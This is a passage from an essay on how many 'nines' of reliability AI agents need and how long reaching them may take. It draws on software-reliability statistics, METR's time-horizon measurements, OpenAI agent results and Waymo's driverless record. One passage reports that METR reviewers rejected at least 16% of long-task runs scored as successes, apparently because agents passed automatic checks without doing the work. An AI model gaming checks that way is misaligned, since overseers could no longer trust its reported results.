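If one task fails, the company needs about 4,700 tasks instead of 3,000 to show a 99.9% success rate. If engineers then change the system to fix the failure, the earlier successes may no longer count in full, because the fix could have introduced a worse fault. Littlewood and Strigini say the only way to be confident about a fix seems to be running the program for a long time afterwards without any failure.

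These numbers are manageable for many ordinary jobs. The firm in the earlier invoice example could stop checking once it knew that fewer than one payment in 250 was wrong. It could show this with about 750 correct payments in a row, which would cost $1,500 to check at $2 each. But if each task takes an expert a day to check, showing 99.9% reliability would take one expert about twelve years of full-time work.

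For the most dangerous uses, testing would take too long to show that a system is reliable enough. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system meeting their aircraft standard would run for about ten billion hours on average before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running day and night, engineers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that if you know only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, you should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. If you believe after that test that it will probably run for a million hours, you must have believed it almost as strongly before the test.

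Other kinds of evidence provide only limited assurance. If all you know is that a company's method has produced a sufficiently reliable system ten times out of ten, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11 in 12 chance, about 92%, that the next system will also be reliable enough. That can't justify much confidence in a system that must almost never fail. Engineers can also have several teams write the same program and use the majority output, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Mathematical proofs can rule out some faults, but they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

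Regulators still have to decide whether to allow such systems. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) says that expensive analyses used to support claims that accidents are very improbable "are so often wrong".

Testing is much faster when engineers can run tests more quickly than people use the system. Butler and Finelli considered a program that receives one input a day and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second. Showing that it meets the aircraft standard would take about 1.3 years instead of more than a million years. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at that speed would save no time. Faster testing could help with an AI system that handles a few tasks a day, provided another program can decide whether each result is right.

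### How much input a nine takes

If every nine takes the same amount of time, a project that has reached 90% success and needs 99.9% is one third done. It looks almost finished because its success rate has only 9.9 percentage points left to gain. A manager who treats 90% success as 90% of the work makes the same mistake as the team that measured its progress against a bad schedule.

But the evidence from testing suggests that each nine costs far *more* than the one before. To see how both can be true, write the failure rate as

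failure rate = *c* / *x*^*b*,

where *x* is the total input so far, such as hours of testing, training data or computing power, and *c* and *b* are constants. To cut the failure rate tenfold, developers have to multiply *x*^*b* by ten, which means multiplying *x* by 10^(1/*b*). If *b* is 1, as in Bishop and Bloomfield's bound, each nine needs ten times the input. If *b* is 0.5, it needs a hundred times. Littlewood and Strigini's command and control system had a *b* of about 0.53.

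How long this takes depends on how quickly the input grows. If *b* is 0.5, each added nine needs a hundredfold increase in input, which takes two years when the input grows tenfold a year. The table compares this with slower growth, and with a project that adds the same amount of input every year after reaching its first nine at the end of year one.

| *b* | Input needed for each nine | Time per nine if input grows tenfold a year | Time per nine if input doubles each year | Second nine if yearly input stays constant |
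|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 1 year | 3.3 years | year 10 |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 2 years | 6.6 years | year 100 |
| 0.25 | 10,000 times | 4 years | 13.3 years | year 10,000 |

If failures fall as a power of the input, nines can arrive at equal intervals only when the input grows exponentially. Karpathy's rough figure of two years per nine would fit an input that grew tenfold a year if *b* is 0.5, or about threefold a year if *b* is 1. He described each nine as the same amount of *work*, which could also be true if he meant repairs by engineers. In Butler and Finelli's example, each nine took about the same number of repairs but ten times as much testing as the one before.

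The "march of nines" is therefore consistent with smooth trends. A failure rate that falls tenfold every two years makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, like the growth of solar power in Kokotajlo's example. Someone who extends that line to 99.9% reliability has already allowed for the slow finish and shouldn't add it again. But extending a trend in how long a task AI can complete half the time doesn't allow for it, because a system can succeed half the time without being dependable.

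The line can also bend. If *b* is 0.5 and the input goes from growing tenfold a year to doubling each year, the time per nine rises from two years to almost seven. This is a serious problem for forecasts of several more nines, because data, money and computing power can't grow tenfold a year indefinitely. Some failures also can't be fixed with more input. If one invoice in 200 is illegible, training can't get a system to pay 99.9% of them correctly. Someone has to change the job, for example by having the system send illegible invoices back.

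Better methods can bend the line the other way by reducing *c* or raising *b*. In the table's constant-input column, the second nine arrives in year 100, but no team waits that long. A team that gets there sooner has either found much more input or changed how the system works. A forecaster who uses only the formula will miss the second possibility.

The formula also helps in choosing whether to multiply a forecast or add a fixed number of years to it. If *b* is 0.5 and inputs grow tenfold a year, a forecast that leaves out two nines is four years too short, whatever its length. If the forecast assumes that growth rate but inputs grow tenfold every two years, all the progress that depends on them takes twice as long, and Erdil's multiplier is the right correction.

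## From demonstration to dependable use in machine learning

Programmers can usually fix a fault in ordinary software by tracing it to a few lines of code and changing them. Developers can't fix a language model this way, because its behavior comes from the data they trained it on. They can change the data, the model or its instructions, but any of these changes may also spoil answers that were already right. Sculley and colleagues at Google described this problem as "changing anything changes everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015).

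Updates that break working cases can stop a system from improving long before it is good enough. Suppose a system passes 800 of 1,000 test cases, and each update fixes 40% of the remaining failures but breaks 1% of the cases that worked. The first update raises the success rate from 80% to 87%, and the fourth raises it from 94% to a little over 95%. The rate levels off at about 97.6%, where each update breaks as many cases as it fixes. To reach 99.9% with the same 40% fix rate, the developers would have to break only one working case in 2,500 with each update.

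Machine learning teams also often lack a specification they can use to judge when a product is finished. A payroll program is done when it calculates everyone's pay correctly, but nobody can write down every good answer to a question about somebody's career. Bottaro, who worked on an AI product at the networking site LinkedIn, told CIO Dive, a trade news site, that the team's evaluation criteria "grew and grew because it's very hard to codify" what a good answer is. Teams therefore spend some of the final stage of development working out what the product should do.

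### Two late products

LinkedIn described that project in 2024. According to The Decoder's *LinkedIn shares insights into the challenges of putting LLMs to work*, 80% of the product worked within a month, but the team needed another four months to reach 95%. Users expected more than 99% of answers to be great, and the team found that even with the best models, it took "a lot of work and creativity to gain every 1%".

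If we treat these percentages as success rates, the failure rate fell to 20% in the first month, a gain of 0.7 nines. Over the next four months it fell to 5%, a gain of 0.15 nines a month. Progress slowed almost fivefold even when measured in nines, and at the slower pace LinkedIn would have needed nearly five more months to reach 99%. This reading is rough because CIO Dive describes the 80% as a share of the team's target for the whole experience, not as the proportion of answers that were good.

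Bottaro said that most of the team's effort went into adjusting the product rather than building it, which the engineers hadn't expected. Some of the adjustments also worked against each other. For example, having the model reason step by step improved its answers but made them slower and more expensive.

Apple's new version of its voice assistant, Siri, took much longer. Apple demonstrated it in June 2024 and later said it would arrive in 2026. Shrivastava, in *Apple reportedly pushes back plans to release revamped Siri to iOS 27*, relays a Bloomberg report that Apple missed an internal target of March 2026. In tests early that year, Siri sometimes misunderstood requests or took too long to handle them. It also cut people off mid-sentence and passed questions to ChatGPT that it should have answered itself, according to The Hans India's *Apple’s Gemini-Powered Siri Update Faces Delay Amid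 Technical Challenges*.

By June 2026, the new Siri was part of iOS 27, Apple's next phone software, and Apple's Mike Rockwell was explaining why it had taken longer than expected (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*). Christoffel used a test version for a month and was satisfied on all the main points (2026, *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*). Apple planned to release the new Siri to the public that fall, about 27 months after the demonstration.

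That is an overrun ratio of about 1.3 against the March 2026 target. The ratio against Apple's first plan is probably higher, since Shrivastava describes the slip as one more in a series. But Apple spent only part of the 27 months finishing the product, because it also had a research problem. In early 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple would build its next models on Google's Gemini, so Apple was replacing the most important component a year and a half after the demonstration.

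One product took five months to get close to good enough, and the other took more than two years. Reporters also write more about products that ran into trouble than about those that didn't, so two such stories can't establish a typical delay.

### How METR measures an agent

METR's time horizon gives forecasters much better data on AI agents. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on each task, normally six times, fits a curve to the agent's chance of success against the human time, and reads the horizon off the curve.

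Kwa and colleagues originally found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months, but it has grown faster since. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicts that growth will slow again once labs can no longer rapidly increase the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning. A four-month doubling time is therefore a reasonable figure for 2026, but it reflects a period of fast growth that may not last.

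METR has had trouble measuring the newest models with its test suite. It estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* notes that only five of the suite's 228 tasks were that long. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes a May 2026 METR report that put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. METR judged that the companies' unreleased models were probably at 16 hours or more for 50% success and 3 to 4 hours for 80%.

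Those figures cover February and March 2026, and companies have released stronger models since. METR has also added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used them to update the measurements in November.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated both, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At a four-month doubling time, that error would shift the date when AI reaches a given horizon by about five months, which is tolerable in a forecast of several years.

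### The half-life model

A company can learn little from a 50% horizon about when it can stop checking an agent's work. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple way to use the 50% horizon to estimate horizons at the higher success rates that companies need. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, with task length measured by how long a person would take.

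If the chance of getting through one minute is *q*, the chance of getting through *t* minutes is *q*^*t*. At the 50% horizon, *h*, this equals one half, so *q* is 2^(−1/*h*). The chance of completing a task of length *t* is therefore

success rate = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and *h* is the agent's half-life. An agent three hours into a job is as likely to fail in the next minute as it was in the first minute. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 70% of two-hour tasks should complete 49% of four-hour ones.

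Setting the success rate to 0.99 gives a 99% horizon of *t* = *h*/69. The divisor is 69 because an agent that gets each of 69 equal pieces of a task right 99% of the time gets all of them right 0.99^69 of the time, which is almost exactly half. Under this model, an agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success has a 99% horizon of about ten minutes.

The agent reaches 99% success on the full 12-hour task once its half-life has grown 69-fold, which takes 6.1 doublings. The table shows how long it takes for an agent to go from completing a task half the time to completing it more often.

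| Success rate needed | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Doublings needed | Wait if horizons double every 4 months | Wait if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 1.6 | 7 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 2.7 | 11 months | 19 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 6.1 | 24 months | 43 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 9.4 | 38 months | 66 months |

Each nine of reliability after the second takes 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the faster pace and 23 months at the slower one. The slower figure happens to be close to Karpathy's rough estimate for cars.

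The waits don't depend on how far away the 50% date is. A forecaster who expects agents to complete a month-long project half the time by 2028 would add two years for 99% success, and so would one who expects it by 2038. So the half-life model supports adding a fixed number of years, as long as the forecaster has the doubling time right.

### Where the model fails

80% is the easiest level to test because METR publishes measurements for it. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists them for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (The Decoder) gives them for Opus 4.5, which was released a few months later.

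| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon the model predicts | 80% horizon METR measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Best public models, early 2026 | about 12 hours | 3 hours 52 minutes | about 1.5 hours |

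The prediction was good for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, though it is slightly too low if we use METR's other estimates for that model, 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. For later models, the prediction is roughly 1.5 to 3.4 times the measured 80% horizon. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was double GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer.

METR considers the 50% and 80% trends very similar, and the measurements are noisy enough that it may be right. For the best public models of early 2026, the interval around the 80% horizon ran from 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes, and the interval around the 50% horizon ran from 5 to 61 hours. Still, if the 50% figure is right, the model's figure of 3 hours 52 minutes is well above the interval around the 80% horizon.

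Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a slightly more flexible formula to METR's data:

success rate = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*).

If *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. If *k* is below 1, the risk of failure per minute appears to fall as the task goes on, so the agent does better on long tasks and worse on short ones than the half-life model predicts. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every AI model and usually about 0.6.

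With a *k* of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 1 hour 49 minutes, much closer to METR's figure. But the 99% horizon falls from ten minutes to about 37 seconds. Going from 50% to 99% success on one task takes ten doublings instead of six, or 41 months instead of 24 at the faster pace. Each further nine, such as from 99% to 99.9%, takes about 22 months.

METR uses a different curve, which fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's. Ord points out that Hamilton's formula gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does. A factor of twenty is more than four doublings of the horizon, so the choice between two curves that fit about equally well can change the estimated date of 99% reliability by almost a year and a half. Ord slightly prefers Hamilton's but calls the 99% horizon "deeply uncertain".

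The 37-second figure for AI agents may be misleading as well as uncertain, because the same method gives an implausible result for people. Hamilton also fitted a curve to the results of the people who attempted METR's tasks and got a *k* of about 0.37. Their 50% horizon was about an hour and a half, so the same formula puts their 99% horizon at less than a tenth of a second. Yet companies let professionals like these work for hours without checking every keystroke. Some of the people who failed were presumably less able than others or lacked background that an employee would have, so a curve fitted to all of them is a poor guide to what a good engineer can do dependably.

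METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones would ruin the result. If a setup mistake made one task in fifty impossible, a perfect agent would score 98%. The AI critic Gary Marcus is right to complain, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR expects the trend at those levels to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, but this expectation is also an extrapolation.

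### Luck or difficulty

As Ord noted in his first paper, a curve like Hamilton's can appear when some tasks are just harder than others. Hamilton's result therefore does not necessarily show that agents become less likely to fail as they work on a task.

Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a half-life of 16 hours on the easy ones and one hour on the hard ones. On three-hour tasks, the agent completes 88% of the easy ones and 12% of the hard ones, so its overall 50% horizon is three hours. It completes 25% of 16-hour tasks, nearly all of them easy, whereas a single half-life of three hours would imply a success rate of about 2.5%. The overall risk of failure per hour appears to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each task.

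Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that better measurements of the curve can't rule out a risk of failure that rises during each task, whether researchers fit METR's curve or Hamilton's.

If the risk of failure per minute is constant, as the half-life model assumes, running a task four times in a row is like running a task four times as long once. The task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding all four times should therefore be a quarter of its ordinary horizon, even if tasks differ in difficulty. Zhao cites a calculation by Merlet Echavarría in which the four-run horizon was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, on average, than the ordinary one, so agents that solve a task once are more likely to solve it again than the model implies.

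Zhao's own analysis suggests the same for the five most advanced models in METR's first data release. For the second release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Even a clear result could mean either that the risk rises during a task or that human time is only a loose measure of difficulty. Distinguishing these explanations would require experiments that vary the length of a single task. Zhao also had to assume that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of long tasks isn't harder than the mix of short ones.

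Agents often get the same result when they repeat a task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83% of cases a model either succeeded on every run of a task or failed on every run. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases. METR found a similar pattern for GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 always solved about a third of these tasks, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

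A 50% success rate depends partly on the tasks and partly on chance. A firm could give the agent the third of tasks it always solves, years before the agent reaches 99% on all of them. Under the half-life model, the firm would have to wait.

But "always" here means on every one of about six runs. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would succeed on all six more than half the time, so many of the tasks in the dependable third may be less dependable than they look. A firm would need to see about 300 successes in a row to be confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time. It would also need to be able to tell in advance which third a new task belongs to.

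Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's reliability into four parts: whether it gets the same result each time, whether it copes with unusual conditions, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do. They conclude that making an agent more capable doesn't automatically make it more reliable, so developers have to measure both.

METR's figures give some support to that conclusion. Between GPT-5 and the best public models of early 2026, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold and the 80% horizon less than fourfold. But the 80% horizon doesn't measure only consistency, since an agent can also raise it by learning to reliably solve tasks it couldn't solve before. Merlet Echavarría's averages cover all models together, so they can't show whether newer models repeat their successes more often.

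### Agents on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, reports how often the company's agents complete its own researchers' tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

These results are a good test of the half-life model because Ord didn't use them to build it. The tasks in the second group are about twice as long as those in the first, so the model predicts that their success rate will be the square of the first group's. That gives 5% in March and 21% in October, both well below the rates OpenAI found. Success again fell less on the longer tasks than it would if the risk of failure per minute were constant.

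The *level* of success is much lower than METR's measurements would suggest. In early 2026, METR found that the best public models completed 80% of 1.5-hour tasks and 50% of 12-hour tasks, which implies roughly 70% for three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 23% in March. The gap is understandable because METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while a researcher's task may depend on a conversation from last week. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result rather than only checking whether it passes automatic tests.

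Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had been scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, which suggests that agents had found ways to pass without doing the work. A company that relied on automatic scoring would have accepted those runs.

OpenAI's agents have nevertheless improved quickly. In October they did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could complete at a given low success rate more than doubled in seven months, whichever curve is fitted to the data. Progress at high success rates seems to have been slower. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's chart predicted. A forecaster interested in dependable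 agents should give more weight to the 80% result, even though growth at low success rates is easier to measure.

The type of work matters at least as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but 35% when launching them and 25% when writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. Someone still has to review all of the work, so even the agents that monitor training runs aren't ready to deploy unless a missed problem would do very little harm.

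The gap between demonstration and dependable use remains for the newest models. The research group Epoch AI gave six of them tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

METR found a similar weakness in work that depends on judgment in its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Labs have improved coding and mathematics quickly through reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer, and no program can check whether a test is worth running. We can't use the half-life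 model to estimate how many doublings away 99% success is for this kind of work, because the model requires a task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and METR's staff saw no successes.

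## Driverless cars as the test case

Both sides use driverless cars as evidence. The cars are a good test because their makers publish mileage and crash rates, and because Christiano made bets with specific dates on how quickly the cars would spread. AI agents don't have a record like that yet.

### From one good ride to ten markets

Google started its driverless car project in 2009. Karpathy took his faultless ride in one of its cars in about 2014 and thought afterwards that the technology was very close. But a single ride was weak evidence, because a car that needs help on one ride in ten would still give most visitors a perfect trip.

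Companies were confident too. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. It took eight years, an overrun ratio of 1.6. In 2016 Ford promised robotaxis without steering wheels by 2021, but never launched them.

Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, which opened fully driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*. At first the service covered only some suburbs of Phoenix. Waymo (2023) announced its first million driverless miles in February 2023. By spring 2026, it was driving that far every two days.

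Waymo added most of the new cities late and in quick succession. In February 2026 it added Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, bringing its total to ten metropolitan markets, according to WLRN's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets*. Compton (2026) counted 14 cities at the start of September in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Las Vegas became the 15th later that month.

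How long all this took depends on where you start and stop counting.

| From | To | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon's self-driving truck, 1986 | First public driverless service, 2020 | 34 years |
| Start of Google's project, 2009 | First public driverless service, 2020 | 11 years |
| Karpathy's ride, 2014 | First public driverless service, 2020 | 6 years |
| Karpathy's ride, 2014 | Ten markets, 2026 | 12 years |
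| Start of Google's project, 2009 | First public freeway rides, 2025 | 16 years |

The six-year wait is probably the closest comparison for a forecaster who has just seen an impressive AI demonstration. That wait ended when the public could first use the system somewhere, and wide use came later.

Waymo is still missing targets. In February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week and aimed to pass a million by the end of the year. By September it was giving a little over 500,000 with about 4,000 cars, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). That is about 125 rides per car per week, so a million rides would take about 8,000 cars. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relays a report that Waymo wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, but it had about 4,000 in October. If rides keep growing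 at the same percentage rate as from February to September, Waymo will reach a million a week around the middle of 2028.

### Freeways

Waymo had wanted to drive on freeways since 2009 but didn't offer the public driverless freeway rides until November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

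Events the following year supported the second half of that remark. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May 2026, partly because cars had tried to drive through construction sites (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). It issued a recall in June and resumed the rides in July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction zone near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. The company then suspended public freeway rides everywhere but continued testing with people behind the wheel (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026).

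Later that month, Waymo recalled about 4,500 cars because 11 had entered closed freeway lanes since the start of October. Three of the 11 did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo changed where its cars could go to avoid such closures, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). So at least two attempts to fix the problem, one in the summer and one in November, had failed.

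City service continued throughout. In November, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) counted 15 metropolitan areas with driverless rides, while *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (WFTV, 2026) counted 13. Both reported that only five had offered freeway rides. A forecaster who asked in 2014 when driverless cars would be ready could reasonably have received one answer for city streets and a later one for freeways.

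### Christiano's bets

In early 2016 Christiano bet at even odds that the public would be able to hail driverless cars in ten American cities by July 2023. Almost everyone he talked to disagreed, so he made about a dozen such bets. In April 2016 he put the probability at 60%. By 2018 his estimate was below 50%, and in July 2023 he conceded because only Phoenix clearly qualified.

The tenth market opened in February 2026, about 9.8 years after April 2016. July 2023 would have been 7.25 years, so the overrun ratio is just under 1.4. He gave a 60% chance to July 2023, so his median date was somewhat earlier, and the ratio measured against it would be slightly higher.

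When Christiano conceded, a reader asked him for a new forecast. His median estimate was that the public would be able to hail a driverless car in ten of the fifty largest cities in 2.5 years, or by January 2026, and it was off by about a month.

With two forecasts of different lengths from the same person, we can try out the corrections that Kokotajlo and Erdil argued about.

| Forecast | Uncorrected date | Doubled | Plus three years | Tenth market |
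|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016, 7.25 years | July 2023 | October 2030 | July 2026 | February 2026 |
| July 2023, 2.5 years | January 2026 | July 2028 | January 2029 | February 2026 |

Adding three years to Christiano's first forecast would have made it nearly right, while doubling the predicted wait would have overshot by more than four years. Either correction would have made his second forecast less accurate. The second may have needed no correction because by July 2023 he could watch a working service spread, whereas in 2016 he was guessing when one would exist. But two forecasts by one person can't establish that explanation.

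Both results depend on what counts as an open city. In February the four new markets admitted only a limited number of invited riders. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced on 14 October that anyone could now ride in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, which brought the number of fully open markets to at least nine. If the tenth opened around then, the ratio for the first forecast rises only from 1.36 to 1.45, but the ratio for the second rises from almost exactly 1 to 1.3.

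Counting by city instead of metropolitan area still gives ten for the second forecast. Orlando strictly shouldn't count, because it isn't one of the fifty largest American cities, but San Jose is, and Waymo's San Francisco service also reaches it.

A well-calibrated forecaster can also lose these bets, because events with a 60% chance fail to happen 40% of the time. Christiano decided in hindsight that 30% to 40% would have been a better forecast in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. He called the experience a fairly small reason to trust skeptics more.

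### Tesla's dates

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in December 2015 that complete autonomy was about two years away. In April 2019 he said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. According to WLRN, Tesla was still testing its service in only a few cities in February 2026. By then, the overrun ratio for the 2015 forecast had passed 5.

Averaging that figure with Christiano's 1.4 would be a mistake. Musk gave no probabilities, and Tesla was selling cars on the promise that they would one day drive themselves, so an early date was good for business even if it was wrong. His announcements show what Tesla wanted its customers and investors to believe. They are weak evidence of how far off a forecaster who is trying to be accurate will be.

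Repeating the promise doesn't add much evidence either, because someone who says "next year" five years in a row is making one mistake about one technology. The pattern fits Hartree's remark that the time to completion tends to become constant.

Large investments in driverless cars aren't good evidence of overconfident forecasts, as Christiano pointed out. Investors once valued Waymo's rival Cruise at $30 billion. If success would have made Cruise worth $300 billion, that price made sense to an investor who gave it a 10% chance of succeeding.

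### How many miles prove a car safe

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles, or one every 92 million miles. By the rule used earlier for invoices, the cars would have to drive about three times that distance, or 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to do this.

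Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. The relative error in a count is inversely proportional to the square root of the count, so an estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths, which is (1.96/0.2)².

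At the time, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles. Paddock said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that even 10 million miles wouldn't be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, including 50.7 million in the previous three months. It must have passed 275 million in early July, ten years after the calculation. Reaching 8.8 billion would take another 42 years at the April-to-June pace, or about five if its annual mileage doubled every year.

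Passing 275 million miles doesn't provide the proof Kalra and Paddock described, though. The figure assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it doesn't yet have enough miles for a meaningful comparison. Its total also combines miles driven by many versions of the software, in cities with almost no snow.

The mileage needed also depends on how safe the cars are. If their death rate is a fifth of the human rate, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that they are safer. Human drivers would cause about 6.3 deaths over that distance. They would have a 5% chance of causing two or fewer, while the cars would have an 87% chance. Waymo would reach that mileage at the end of 2027 at its spring pace.

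Injuries are much more common than deaths, so Waymo has already driven enough miles to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* had enough data at 56.7 million miles to test injury crashes and serious injury crashes. In the latest figures, Waymo has had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. That is an improvement of about 0.75 nines for injury crashes and 1.3 nines for the serious ones.

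Waymo calculated those numbers itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found much the same. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than the human rate, and its rate of crashes that people would normally report to the police was 68% lower. The rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

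Critics quoted by Infobae object that the human drivers in Waymo's comparison include distracted people and people in old cars, so the result may mostly show that automatic braking works. Automatic braking probably explains only a small part of the difference. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent models and 92% fewer than drivers in general.

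Waymo's remaining injury crashes are also harder to prevent. It had 15 at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's total. In many of them another driver presumably hit the Waymo from behind, and better software can prevent only some of these crashes. Waymo's next nine of reliability may therefore depend partly on how other people drive.

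These comparisons leave out freeways, and the cars that drove into closed lanes don't seem to have hit anything. A company could therefore correctly conclude from its crash statistics that its cars are much safer than human drivers, without knowing that they can't be trusted near a road crew.

### What held the cars up

As far as outsiders can tell, technology explains most of the wait before 2020. Waymo had plenty of money and could test on public roads with a backup driver, yet it took about six years to get from Karpathy's ride to a public service in a few suburbs. The freeway trouble shows that technical problems continued long after that. Waymo's cars still send requests for human guidance when they can't interpret a situation.

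**Proof of safety** delayed the launch less than Kalra and Paddock's numbers might suggest, because Waymo didn't wait for it and opened to the public more than two years before it reached a million driverless miles. Waymo decides whether a new version is safe enough by using a safety case, a structured argument backed by simulations, tests and other evidence, rather than by counting deaths. Preparing that argument takes time, but nobody outside Waymo can say how much. An AI company could also use a safety case, and probably would have to for any job where serious failures are rare.

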